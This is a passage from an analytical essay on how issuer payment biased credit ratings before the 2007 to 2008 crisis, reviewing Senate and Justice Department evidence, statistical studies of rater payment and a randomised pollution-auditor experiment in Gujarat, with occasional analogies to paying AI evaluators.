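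These documents concern different deals and models, so nobody can follow a single bond through all the steps. The subcommittee came closest to doing so with Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1, which the Swiss bank UBS was arranging. On March 30, 2007, an S&P analyst complained that the UBS banker had refused for the third time to model the payments by S&P's criteria. A senior director saw no reason to tolerate this and thought the deals were "likely not to perform". The analysts carried on, and the BBB tranche failed the test by one hundredth of a percentage point, even before they applied any stress. A day later they found a mistake that had made the model too harsh, and the tranche passed.

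On April 10, S&P gave three of Vertical's nine tranches its top grade and rated only one junk. Moody's gave similar ratings. By October, Moody's had cut all but one of Vertical's securities to junk, and S&P's final grade for every tranche was D, for default.

The subcommittee presents the episode as an effort to please a client. The mistake may have been real, in which case correcting it was good practice. But analysts under pressure look for mistakes mainly in deals that fail. Suppose 50 of 100 deals deserve to pass, and the model misjudges one in ten of both the good deals and the bad ones. Five good deals fail and five bad ones pass. If the analysts recheck only the failures, they pass the five good deals, and every remaining error favors the issuer, even though nobody has lied. An AI evaluator would produce the same bias if it reran a test whenever the developer disputed a bad result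 but accepted good results the first time.

### An unpublished standard at Moody's

*Annex 1* (2017), a Justice Department statement that Moody's accepted, describes how the company loosened its Aaa standard. Since 1989 Moody's had used a table of the expected loss (the likelihood of a loss times its size) allowed for each grade. In March 2004 staff warned in an internal memo that Moody's might be unable to compete in synthetic CDOs, which track other bonds without owning them, under the existing Aaa standard. The next month a committee called the strict target "a serious business issue" and allowed analysts to use the geometric mean of the Aaa target and the target one notch below. The committee decided not to announce the change formally.

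The table shows what the change allowed at a ten-year horizon. The geometric mean of the two targets, 0.0055 and 0.055 percent, is the square root of their product.

| Standard for a Aaa grade | Expected loss allowed | Loss on a $100 million tranche |
|---|---|---|
| Published target | 0.0055% | $5,500 |
| Geometric mean, from 2004 | 0.0174% | $17,400 |
| Arithmetic mean, an option from 2006 | 0.0303% | $30,300 |

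The committee had an analytical reason as well as a commercial one for using the easier standard, since the published target was much stricter than the historical record of Aaa corporate bonds required. The secrecy is harder to excuse, because many arrangers knew about the easier standard while Moody's published nothing about it for the general market.

The effect on ratings was small, however. When Moody's removed the geometric mean from its public model in 2010, it said the new results were about half a notch more conservative. This practice was the most clear-cut breach of a published standard in either settlement, but it explains very little of the collapse, because a fall from AAA to the highest junk grade is ten notches.

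Other changes probably mattered more. In 2004 and 2005, as issuers filled CDOs with more and more mortgage debt, Moody's revised its assumptions about how likely loans were to fail together. In tests of proposed versions on four deals, the two CDOs made of mortgage securities needed less protection than under the old method, a mixed deal needed about the same, and a CDO made of other CDOs needed more. Managers observed in February 2005 that the change had made Moody's more competitive. Four deals are too few to show that the new assumptions were generally looser, but the two that needed less protection were of a kind that later failed in large numbers.

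Since 2001, Moody's had used a shortcut tool for ordinary mortgage securities. The tool did not calculate expected loss for tranches below Aaa, although Moody's told investors that its grades measured expected loss. In October 2007 a senior manager wrote that a first check had found the ratings "4 notches off".

### Old ratings and too few people

An agency also has to keep its ratings up to date after the sale, but this work wins it no new deals. The Senate exhibits include a June 2006 message from S&P about a backlog of out-of-date ratings, on top of a project covering 863 deals. By December, nearly 1,000 deals had data more than a month old. An internal calculation in April 2007 showed that the mortgage monitoring group was seven people short. Moody's had similar problems. Witt (2010), a former managing director in its CDO group, told the crisis commission that he didn't feel Moody's was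 getting these ratings wrong in 2005, but thought it was spending far too little on getting them right.

When the agencies improved a model, they often kept rating existing bonds with the old one, a practice known as grandfathering. An old bond could therefore keep a grade that an identical new bond would not have earned. These outdated grades also affected the ratings of new CDOs, because CDO models used the grades of the bonds each CDO held as inputs. The calculation behind a new AAA could thus include an outdated BBB.

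Some of this was incompetence or a failure to keep up with growth. But both firms were earning record revenue and could have hired seven more analysts. Managers chose where to spend, and new deals brought in more money than monitoring. An agency paid by investors might also have neglected monitoring if they could not see how much it did.

S&P's staff noticed the trouble early. In November 2006 the head of mortgage monitoring sent executives a spreadsheet named "Subprime_Trouble". In more than half of the subprime deals S&P had rated that year, seriously overdue loans already equalled at least a quarter of the cushion protecting the lowest-rated tranche from losses. On February 7, 2007 her staff recommended a public warning on tranches from about 30 deals and a private watch on about 20 more. Their agenda proposed further rating actions only after S&P had discussed the impact on its structured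 finance business. Five days later a committee that included staff who rated new deals limited the public warning to 18 tranches from 11 deals.

The Justice Department's agreed facts include conflicting accounts of why the committee did this. The head of monitoring wrote at the time that she was "fine with where we are", but several colleagues remembered her complaining regularly that executives stopped her from downgrading because they feared for the ratings business. Another manager said he had heard that the executive in charge of structured finance, who did not work on the analytical side, had decided that downgrades would only be gradual.

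In June, analysts reran all 18,000 subprime ratings that S&P had issued since 1996. For tranches rated BBB or lower, seriously overdue loans exceeded the entire cushion against losses on average. On July 10, S&P put 612 classes of subprime securities on watch and tightened its criteria, and large downgrades followed two days later. From February until then, it had kept rating CDOs full of subprime bonds, including one called Vertical, without allowing for the downgrades its analysts expected.

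### What former staff said, and the agencies' answer

*Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (Raiter, 2010) puts the SEC's weak oversight first among the causes. Raiter, who ran S&P's residential mortgage ratings until 2005, testified that S&P had developed models based on much larger samples of loans but never used them. Jerome Fons, a former head of credit policy at Moody's, told Congress in October 2008 that the issuer-pays model and rating shopping bore much of the blame.

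*Statement of Eric Kolchinsky* (Kolchinsky, 2010) describes a more specific incident. Kolchinsky was running Moody's subprime CDO ratings in September 2007 when he learned that the firm was about to downgrade many 2006 mortgage bonds severely. He believed that rating new CDOs on the old grades would be securities fraud. His manager did nothing, but when Kolchinsky objected to someone more senior, Moody's changed its procedure and stopped the practice. The next month, with Moody's downgrading CDOs daily, managing directors were asked by email why their market share had slipped to 94 percent. Moody's then moved Kolchinsky out of the group.

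Other Moody's staff described pressure on individual analysts. Froeba (2010), in *Testimony of Mark Froeba*, told the crisis commission about fear among analysts, and he told the subcommittee that colleagues had lost their jobs for describing risks accurately. Michalek, in *Statement of Richard Michalek*, named three banks that had asked Moody's to keep him off their deals, and the managing director who had supervised him confirmed the requests. Yuri Yoshizawa, who headed the derivatives group, admitted removing analysts from banks' deals but said she did it to protect the analysts from abuse. When asked, she could not recall ever banning an abusive banker instead.

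The agencies replied that they had made the same mistake about house prices as nearly everyone else. In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, Moody's chief executive said that the firm had monitored the market aggressively. Moody's calculated that even with widespread defaults, a Aaa bond would not lose money until foreclosed homes sold for only half their appraised value. It had also published warnings about mortgage risk since July 2003 and adjusted its assumptions. The argument has some force. In 2004 the federal agency that insures bank deposits also thought a nationwide plunge in house prices unlikely. And if executives were knowingly gambling with their reputations, it was a bad bet, since shares in Moody's and in S&P's parent company fell nearly 70 percent between January 2007 and January 2009.

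A shared misjudgement explains ratings from 2005 much better than ratings from the spring of 2007. In September 2006 an S&P employee passed on the monitoring chief's estimate that losses on individual loans were reaching the high 40s to low 50s in percent, and suggested that publishing it might be "too much of a powder keg". After the February meeting, S&P's staff expected downgrades, whatever the rest of the market believed.

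The agencies' other defense was that a rating is only an opinion about the future, which can be wrong without being dishonest. This worked well against private investors. When a hedge fund that had bought Vertical securities sued, Moody's and S&P won dismissal, while the court made UBS set aside $35 million for a possible award. The Justice Department's case against S&P relied instead on the agency's promises about its own conduct. S&P's published code stated that the issuer's fee must not be a factor in the analysis, and the department could compare that promise with internal discussions of market share. If an AI evaluator publishes rules on its own independence, investigators can likewise compare them with its correspondence, provided they can obtain it.

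### What emails can prove about causes

Emails are good evidence of what people knew and when. The dates of S&P's emails show that its monitoring staff were not surprised in July 2007, and the 2004 goals for CDO Evaluator show that a senior manager wanted a model that would win business. Neither shows how many ratings would have been different without the fee.

Investigators published a few hundred documents out of millions, and chose them because they were damaging. Nobody counted how often an analyst refused a banker without further dispute. Some of the best-known emails record refusals. S&P lost the Mizuho deal because it insisted on a larger cushion, so the episode is evidence that S&P kept to its standard as well as of the pressure that followed. Complaints about bankers also survive in writing more often than routine approvals, which may have been more or less lenient.

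The causes are also hard to separate. The Senate subcommittee called the payment system one significant cause among many, including poor models, thin staffing and rules that required investors to hold highly rated bonds. An executive who delays a stricter model may want to protect revenue, may doubt the model, or may want to avoid thousands of re-ratings that the firm lacks the staff to do. The executive can express all of these motives in one email and may not know which was decisive.

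In AI evaluation, the equivalent documents would be messages about which tests to run, draft reports and requests to change them. Outsiders saw the agencies' files only because large, visible losses led public bodies to use their legal powers to demand them, and some of the facts took a decade to come out. If a model's dangers never become visible, a comparable inquiry may not begin.

Isolating the effect of payment on ratings requires comparing raters that judged similar bonds at the same time but were paid differently, and the files do not allow that comparison. If raters paid by investors had been just as generous to the same mortgage securities, house prices and bad models would be a better explanation than the issuers' fees.

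## Statistical studies comparing ratings under different payers

To measure how fees affect ratings, economists have compared ratings that differ mainly in who paid for them or how much they paid. They use published ratings, bond prices and defaults, which cover thousands of bonds, while investigators' files cover a few dozen deals. Agencies with different payers also differ in size, methods and access to the borrower, which makes the effect of the fee hard to isolate.

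### The four years when only Moody's charged issuers

S&P began charging companies for bond ratings in July 1974, four years after Moody's. In the years between, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while subscribers paid S&P. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares their ratings of corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. Before S&P charged issuers, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After the change, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A recession would have affected both agencies, so it cannot easily explain why the gap closed.

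S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, equivalent to raising one bond in five by a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly 10 basis points and saved it $51,000 a year, which implies a typical bond of about $51 million. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had only been aligning its scale with Moody's, its ratings of other bonds should have risen too.

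The study covers only one change at one agency and cannot show which agency's ratings were right before 1974, when S&P may have been too strict. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines that possibility using the switches at both agencies. After an agency began charging issuers, its ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of an agency still charging investors. Companies that received the more optimistic grades also later earned higher profits. On this interpretation, the higher grades reflected better information, because companies tell more to an agency they have hired.

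Both findings could be true. An agency that learns more about every borrower can rank them more accurately overall and still rate the few that pay it most too generously. The accuracy result is also fragile, because a few failures among investment-grade companies can determine which agency looks better.

### Raters that investors pay

A few agencies still sell their ratings to investors, which allows a comparison with more recent data. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's with one of them, Rapid Ratings. Moody's changed its grades less often and was slower to identify companies at risk of default. Agencies defend slow ratings by saying that investors dislike volatile grades, but Moody's still lagged after the study allowed for that preference. Rapid Ratings also had the better accuracy ratio, which measures how consistently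 a rater places the companies that later default near the bottom of its ranking. A ratio of zero is no better than chance, and one means that every defaulter ranked below every survivor.

The two firms differ in more than who pays them. Many investment rules referred to Moody's grades, so a Moody's downgrade could force funds to sell. That gave its analysts a reason for caution unrelated to fees.

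In one study of accounting fraud, however, the issuer-paid S&P downgraded companies earlier than the subscriber-paid Egan-Jones. Huang and Wang, working with Pepa Kraft, examined 177 frauds from 1999 to 2018 at companies that both agencies had rated. S&P began downgrading up to a year before the fraud became public, and Egan-Jones only about two quarters before. On average, S&P's first negative action came 83 to 121 days before Egan-Jones's. At Parmalat, the Italian dairy company that admitted in December 2003 to hiding billions of euros of debt, S&P and Moody's had started downgrading in November 2002. In the spring of 2003, most stock analysts were still recommending that investors buy or hold the shares.

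Huang and Wang attribute S&P's lead over Egan-Jones to private information. Companies that hire S&P show it budgets, forecasts and loan contracts under confidentiality agreements, and its analysts visit them and question senior managers. S&P is also a much larger firm, so some of its lead may come from having more analysts. Neither agency detected fraud well, however. A statistical model built from accounting and market data classified companies correctly only 54 percent of the time. Adding S&P's negative rating actions improved that by 2.5 percent, and adding Egan-Jones's improved it by about 1 percent.

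The two comparisons can be reconciled. Most companies that fail show their decline in their published accounts, so a rater without private access can catch them if it is willing to act. Private access is most useful when a company has falsified those accounts. Such access does not have to depend on who pays the rater. Huang and Wang suggest that regulators could require companies to give certain confidential information to every agency under controlled conditions. A law could require AI companies to give evaluators similar access.

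Investors can also have reasons to want generous ratings. For example, a risky bond with a good rating suits investors whose capital rules depend on ratings. *Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings* (2024) reports that Egan-Jones gave more optimistic and less accurate ratings, and downgraded later, when more of its clients held the rated company's securities. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields.

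A rating agency's owners can also influence its ratings. After Moody's listed its shares in 2000, two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5 percent of it. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favorable ratings than S&P did to bonds from companies in which those two investors had important stakes. The gap was wider when the stakes were larger or had been held longer. Changing who pays the rater can therefore move the conflict to whoever supports it next. An AI evaluator that takes no money from developers could still depend on donors who own shares in those developers.

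### Grades above the agency's own model

None of these comparisons covers the securities that failed in 2007 and 2008. No large body of subscriber-paid ratings exists for them, so economists have looked for other benchmarks, beginning with the agency's own model.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) used one large agency's data on 916 CDOs to compare the share of each deal that the agency's model would have rated AAA with the share that the agency did rate AAA. In a 2009 draft, Griffin and Tang reported that 84 percent of the differences favored the issuer. On average, the agency's adjustment to the model's result added 12.1 percent to the AAA portion. In the fifth of deals with the smallest AAA share under the model, that share was 42.6 percent, and the agency rated 69.4 percent AAA. In the fifth with the largest share under the model, the agency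 made essentially no adjustment, and 85.3 percent of the deal was AAA.

Some of that pattern would appear even if the analysts were honest. When a model scores a deal too low by chance, any sensible correction will raise the score, so the harshest results will attract the largest adjustments. But honest corrections should make ratings more accurate, and deals with larger adjustments instead suffered more downgrades by July 2009. The manager's experience, the deal's insurance and its other protections did not explain the adjustments either.

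The agency also departed from its own standard for default risk. Only 1.4 percent of the AAA tranches issued between January 1997 and March 2007 met its stated limit for AAA, and more than nine in ten met only the limit for AA. From about April 1, 2007, most new deals complied exactly. Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA tranches would have averaged BBB, eight notches lower, if the agency had followed its model and its standard throughout. They estimate the resulting overvaluation at about $94 million a deal, or $86 billion for all 916 deals.

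The model's results were more accurate than the published grades, which is strong evidence against the view that the agency merely had a bad model. The study is weaker evidence that payment influenced the grades, since it covers a single agency and has no data on fees. Analysts who sincerely believed that house prices would keep rising might have overruled a cautious model without considering the client.

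Later evidence from inside the agencies makes sincere optimism a less convincing explanation. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, found that the group rating new deals used more favorable assumptions than the group monitoring existing ones, and that the deals with the most favorable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later. Changes in the underlying loans, the time between the two groups' reports and the collapse of the market did not explain the difference. Both groups worked for the same firm and had access to the same house-price forecasts, and the most obvious difference between them is that the first dealt with banks bringing new business.

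### Clients that bring more business

If fees influence ratings, the clients that bring the most business should get the most favorable ones. He, Qian and Strahan (2012) looked for this in the yields that investors demanded on mortgage securities. According to Efing and Hau's summary in *Structured Debt Ratings* (2015), yields were higher when the issuer had a large market share, which is consistent with investors wanting compensation for the risk of an inflated rating. The test assumes that investors judged this risk correctly, and issuers with a large market share may differ from smaller ones in other ways.

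Efing and Hau compared ratings with the risk of the underlying loans. They studied 672 deals from 1999 to 2011 and measured how much rating business each issuer gave each of the three big agencies in the year around the deal. These amounts differed widely. Bank of America gave S&P 76 percent more than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two equal amounts. By comparing how different agencies treated the same issuer, Efing and Hau could control for issuer traits that all the agencies saw, such as skill or reputation.

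They then converted the ratings of all the tranches in a deal into one number, the average extra yield that investors normally demanded for such ratings. A lower number means better ratings, and the average was 10 basis points. By their calculation, the number was 41 percent lower, or about 4 basis points, for an issuer that gave an agency about four times as much business. The 41 percent is a logarithmic approximation, and the exact difference is nearer 35 percent. An agency could produce an improvement of that size by moving a twentieth of the deal from BBB to AAA.

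The effect was about 2.7 times as strong in the boom years 2004 to 2006 as before, and it was stronger for deals with many tranches, which are harder for outsiders to check. Both results match the economic models' predictions. On average, 33 percent of each deal Moody's rated sat below the top grade as a cushion. For its largest tenth of clients, the average was 26 percent, even though more of the loans behind their deals had fallen behind on payments.

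This evidence is limited because 620 of the 672 deals were European, while American subprime loans lay behind the worst failures. The effect held in a sample of more than 4,000 deals, but about 80 percent of the observations there lacked some of the information on risk. The effect could also reflect rating shopping rather than catering, if issuers give more work to whichever agency is already the most lenient.

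Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, also found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than their finances suggested, yet did not default less often. The benefit was larger for companies with more reason to pressure the agency or to shape the information they gave it. Mählmann concludes that companies learn over time how to game the rating process, which does not require the agency to be dishonest.

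The same companies also buy other services from the agencies, such as advice on managing risk. Since 2010, India has required its agencies to disclose this income for each client. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2015) used the disclosures for 7,083 companies, 473 of which had bought such services. Those 473 were rated about three notches higher than other firms in the same industry. Much of that gap could reflect which firms buy advice, so Baghai and Becker compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year. The agency that also sold the company other services rated it 0.3 notches higher than the others did, about a tenth of the original gap.

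The rest of the difference in ratings looks like a favor, because companies that bought other services from the agency defaulted more often than other companies with the same grade, by about one percentage point a year against an average default rate of 3.8 percent. A one-standard-deviation rise in spending on other services went with a rating 0.24 notches better. Once Baghai and Becker accounted for this spending, payments for the ratings themselves had little additional effect, perhaps because rating fees are fairly standard, while companies can adjust consulting contracts to reward an agency. They acknowledge that companies might instead seek advice from agencies that already underestimate their risk, but think this unlikely. An AI evaluator that also sells consulting or testing tools to the developer it evaluates has the same two sources of income.

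Loan contracts offer a cleaner test, because in some of them the cost of a downgrade differs sharply from one notch to the next. In 2005 Disney agreed to borrow up to $2.25 billion at an interest rate tied to its credit rating. A fall from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, while a fall from A to A− would have raised its interest by up to $225,000 a year. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studied such loans from 2001 to 2016. A one-standard-deviation increase in the cost of a downgrade cut the chance of one in a given quarter by 0.67 percentage points, or 26 percent, from about 2.6 percent to about 1.9 percent.

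The effect was stronger when the client was likely to be more profitable and when the agency's own rating decided the interest rate. It held when a sudden fall in commodity prices did some borrowers damage they could hardly have hidden. Herpfer and Maturana also compared the same loan at different times, which makes it hard to attribute the effect to healthier companies choosing different contracts. The study shows that agencies avoid costing their clients money, but every agency in the data charges issuers, so it does not show that investor-paid agencies would do better.

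The banks that made the loans seem to have known, since they charged a higher interest rate when a downgrade would be costly. A year later, funds that had bought the loans from them no longer earned the same extra return. The least informed buyers bore most of the harm, which is close to the split between sophisticated and trusting investors that Bolton and colleagues assumed.

### What a rival does to the incumbent

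Fitch was a minor agency until the 1990s, when it began to win a significant share of the corporate bond market. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries and years in which its share was larger or smaller. Where Fitch's share was larger, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, which corresponded less closely to bond yields and predicted default less well. Because Fitch did not win its business at random, its growth may not have caused these changes. If it grew fastest in industries where borrowers were changing quickly, the older agencies' ratings might have worsened there anyway.

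Xia's 2014 study compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones, a rival paid by investors, began covering it. The study found that S&P's grades became more responsive to the company's credit risk. Herpfer and Maturana cite this as evidence that investor-paid ratings can discipline issuer-paid ones. But Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it may have chosen those that investors and S&P were starting to watch more closely.

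Together, the two studies suggest that the effect of competition depends on whether the new agency serves issuers or investors. A rival competing for issuers' business gives the incumbent a reason to be lenient, while one that serves investors could embarrass it. If the same holds for AI auditing, adding a second evaluator hired by developers would do less good than adding one that evaluates the same model for the public.

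Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA tranches of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) defaulted more often when rated by both Moody's and S&P than when rated by only one, although investors paid more for tranches with two ratings. Rating shopping alone, in which issuers publish only the most favorable ratings, predicts the opposite, because a tranche with one rating is more likely to have been refused AAA by the other agency. Griffin et al. take the result as evidence that the agencies adjusted their standards under competitive pressure.

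In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) found the reverse for downgrades. By January 2008, tranches with only one rating had been downgraded more often, especially when that rating came from S&P. But a downgrade depends partly on how quickly the agency admits a mistake, so the default evidence deserves more weight. Issuers could still have shopped for ratings in some deals while agencies catered to issuers in others.

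### Ratings after the deals stopped

*Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) examined what S&P did with its existing ratings between July 2007 and June 2009, as the subprime market collapsed. Banks sold $509 billion of subprime bonds in 2006, $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and almost none after that. If fees for new deals were all that kept ratings high, ratings should have fallen to a realistic level once the new deals stopped.

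In April 2008 analysts at UBS predicted that 292 bonds from a widely followed set of 400 would lose at least some principal. S&P still rated 96 of them investment grade, including 24 at AAA. In July UBS named 257 bonds that it expected to lose everything, and all of them did. S&P rated 39 of those investment grade when UBS made the prediction. Market prices also implied heavy losses, and in early 2009 S&P was still forecasting smaller losses on subprime loans than four large banks had forecast months before.

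Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to do better. He also partly blames the payment system, because he thinks decades of selling ratings to issuers had taught the firm that it could make money without being good at credit analysis. He has an interest in the comparison because he was an analyst at UBS during part of the period and worked for Moody's, S&P's main rival, before and after.

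Lucas argues that banks had little power to punish S&P for downgrades by taking other business elsewhere. Most other ratings went to companies that did not care how S&P treated subprime bonds, and a bank boycotting S&P would have had one fewer agency to shop among. By 2008 the banks' own analysts were publishing more pessimistic forecasts than S&P's. This argument is persuasive about fees, but S&P had other reasons to move slowly. With each large downgrade, it was in effect admitting that its original rating was wrong, just as investors were beginning to sue.

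S&P's settlement also casts doubt on the diagnosis of incompetence. Its monitoring staff had recommended public warnings in February 2007, and a committee cut the list down. Some people at S&P could read the loan data, but the firm did not act on what they found. The test does show that stopping the fees is not enough to make ratings accurate. Fitch, also paid by issuers, downgraded subprime bonds furthest in these years, so agencies with the same payers could perform differently.

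A broader defense of issuer-pays came from the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that began as the intellectual home of the New Democrats, a centrist wing of the Democratic Party. Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, argued for the institute that published methods and the need for a good name keep the agencies honest enough, and that no alternative is clearly better. The report does not disclose who funded it. It appeared after advisers to the SEC had spent months discussing other ways to pay the agencies. Mandel's main evidence is that even in the worst markets, securities with higher grades in 2006 defaulted less often over the next ten years:

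| Grade in 2006 | Mortgage securities in default by 2016 | CDOs in default by 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Top grade | 22% | 19% |
| High grade | 46% | 26% |
| Medium grade | 68% | 40% |
| Below investment grade | 82% | 44% |

The ratings ranked the securities in the right order but badly understated their risk. Top-graded mortgage securities defaulted 22 percent of the time, more than a hundred times the 0.19 percent ten-year rate for companies that Fitch rated AAA. Among Fitch's corporate ratings, a 22 percent default rate falls between BB+ and B, well inside junk. A correct ranking is of little use to a pension fund whose rules let it buy anything above a certain grade. Mandel also argues that buyers protect themselves by insisting on ratings from several agencies, which is hard to reconcile with the defaults of CDO tranches that had top grades from both Moody's and S&P.

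### How much the payment explains

Poor models, above all their low estimates of how many loans would fail together, explain much of the disaster. They do not explain the direction in which agencies departed from those models, the softer assumptions on new deals, or the better grades that one issuer received from the agency it used most. A house-price forecast gives an analyst no reason to be more optimistic about an issuer's deals when that issuer brings more business. Access to private information explains why issuer-paid agencies sometimes warn earlier, and it probably improves their ranking of ordinary companies, but it cannot explain why Indian companies that bought extra services defaulted more often than others with the same grade.

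For ordinary corporate debt, the effect of payment on ratings appears real but small. Baghai and Becker estimate it at 0.3 notches. Jiang and colleagues estimate a fifth of a category, which is at most about 0.6 notches if a category means a whole letter with its plus and minus grades. Based on Fitch's ten-year figures, a company rated BBB that was really 0.3 notches worse would default about 4.3 percent of the time instead of 3.7 percent. An investor would hardly notice the difference in one bond, but a large fund would lose money from it across many.

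The effect may even vanish where a mistake would be obvious. *For credit rating agencies, reputation matters* (Weidner, 2022) reports on a study of 537 companies from 2003 to 2015, in which Samuel Bonsall, Karl Muller and colleagues found that the agencies gave more accurate and timely ratings to riskier companies. They attribute this to reputation, since people notice when a company with a top rating goes bankrupt a year later. The study compares issuer-paid ratings with one another, so it cannot show that the fee does no harm. Its result fits the earlier inequality, in which a higher chance of discovery makes honesty more profitable.

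For structured securities the effect was probably larger, but no one has measured it well. Griffin and Tang's eight notches include every departure from the model and the standard, whatever the reason. Efing and Hau's 4 basis points reflect only the difference between favored and less favored clients. If an agency had raised every client's deals by three notches and its best clients' deals by four, they would have found an effect of one notch. The true effect may lie anywhere between the two estimates, and it would have varied with the year and the complexity of the deal.

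The most plausible reading is that payment decided the rating when there was room for doubt. Corporate ratings leave little, because the accounts are familiar and defaults eventually expose mistakes, so the fee had little influence on them. CDO ratings left much more room for doubt, and AI evaluation is closer to them in this respect because evaluators have few settled methods.

All these estimates may reflect factors other than who paid, because issuers chose their agencies, agencies chose their clients, and S&P chose when to change its business model. Ruling that out requires assigning raters or auditors to payers at random.

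## Controlled experiments on who chooses and pays the auditor

In 2009 the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, let four economists assign auditors to factories at random. Factories had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors, much as issuers choose and pay rating agencies. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports what happened when half of the factories lost that choice. Laboratory experiments show the separate effects of choosing and paying, and whether auditors notice their own bias, which the factory experiment could not.

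### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The High Court of Gujarat created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, sampled air and water, and reported to both the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. To try to prevent collusion, the court required audit staff to have technical degrees, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and let the board decertify firms for false reports. It also barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, but this offered little protection because the plant also chose the next firm. Three former SEC chairmen once recommended a similar rotation rule for American financial auditors.

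Plants, auditors and the board all told the economists that the reports were unreliable, and the board reviewed them mostly as a formality. Prices were also too low for many auditors to have taken all the required samples. Full measurements cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800) at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. A plant that wanted a passing report had no reason to pay for real measurements.

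### Four changes for half the plants

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The economists randomly assigned 233 of them to a new audit system, which differed from the old one in four ways, and left the other 240 under the old system.

Duflo and colleagues picked each plant's auditor at random from the firms that had volunteered. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small margin. Staff from engineering colleges then visited a random 20 percent of the sites unannounced, typically ten days later, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. These visits were called back-checks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000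 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The economists raised the money for the pool themselves. The experiment therefore shows how auditors behave when plants do not pay them, but not whether plants would accept a levy to fund such a pool.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Nobody had warned those plants' auditors that this could happen, and the board never saw the results. The economists could then compare the auditor's reading with a true reading under both systems.

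### Fewer false passes and less pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-check readings. The table gives the corresponding figures for all pollutants combined, calculated from the paper's regression estimates.

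| | Readings the auditor reported above the limit | Readings the back-check found above the limit | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 15.5% | 44.3% | 28.8% |
| New system | 33.1% | 38.5% | 5.4% |

The new system cut false passes by about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39 percent of particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the back-checks.

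In the auditors' reports, plants under the new system broke the limits twice as often as the others, although they were actually a little cleaner. A frontier developer that accepts a strict evaluator faces the same problem, because its system card may look worse than that of a rival with a lenient evaluator.

Advance notice of audits probably explains little of the gap under the old system. Plants under both systems knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, while the back-checks came as a surprise, yet the gap nearly disappeared under the new system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and a given firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass at a plant that had not chosen it, which better firms joining the new system cannot explain.

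About six months after the last audits, the economists measured emissions at plants in both groups, including those that had never filed a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter. The average reading was 191 and the limit was 30. Reductions in water pollution accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

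The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of punishment if auditors reported honestly. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution exceeded the limit by less than half. The average cut is sensitive to a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it shrinks to 0.11 when the top 1 percent of readings are capped. The evidence that auditors reported more truthfully is therefore stronger than the evidence that pollution fell. If the same logic holds in AI, a more truthful evaluation will change a developer's conduct only where somebody is ready to act on a bad result.

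Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

### Why the four changes are hard to separate

The plants under the new system got all four changes together, so lawmakers cannot learn from the experiment which of them to copy. The 473 plants were too few to test each change in its own group and measure its effect with any precision.

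Duflo and colleagues argue that each change would be weak without the others. An auditor assigned at random for a fee below cost would still have to skip samples. With higher pay alone, the auditor would keep the extra money or return it to the plant as a discount. With back-checks alone, plants could still rehire the most lenient auditor. This argument is plausible, but the data bear on only parts of it.

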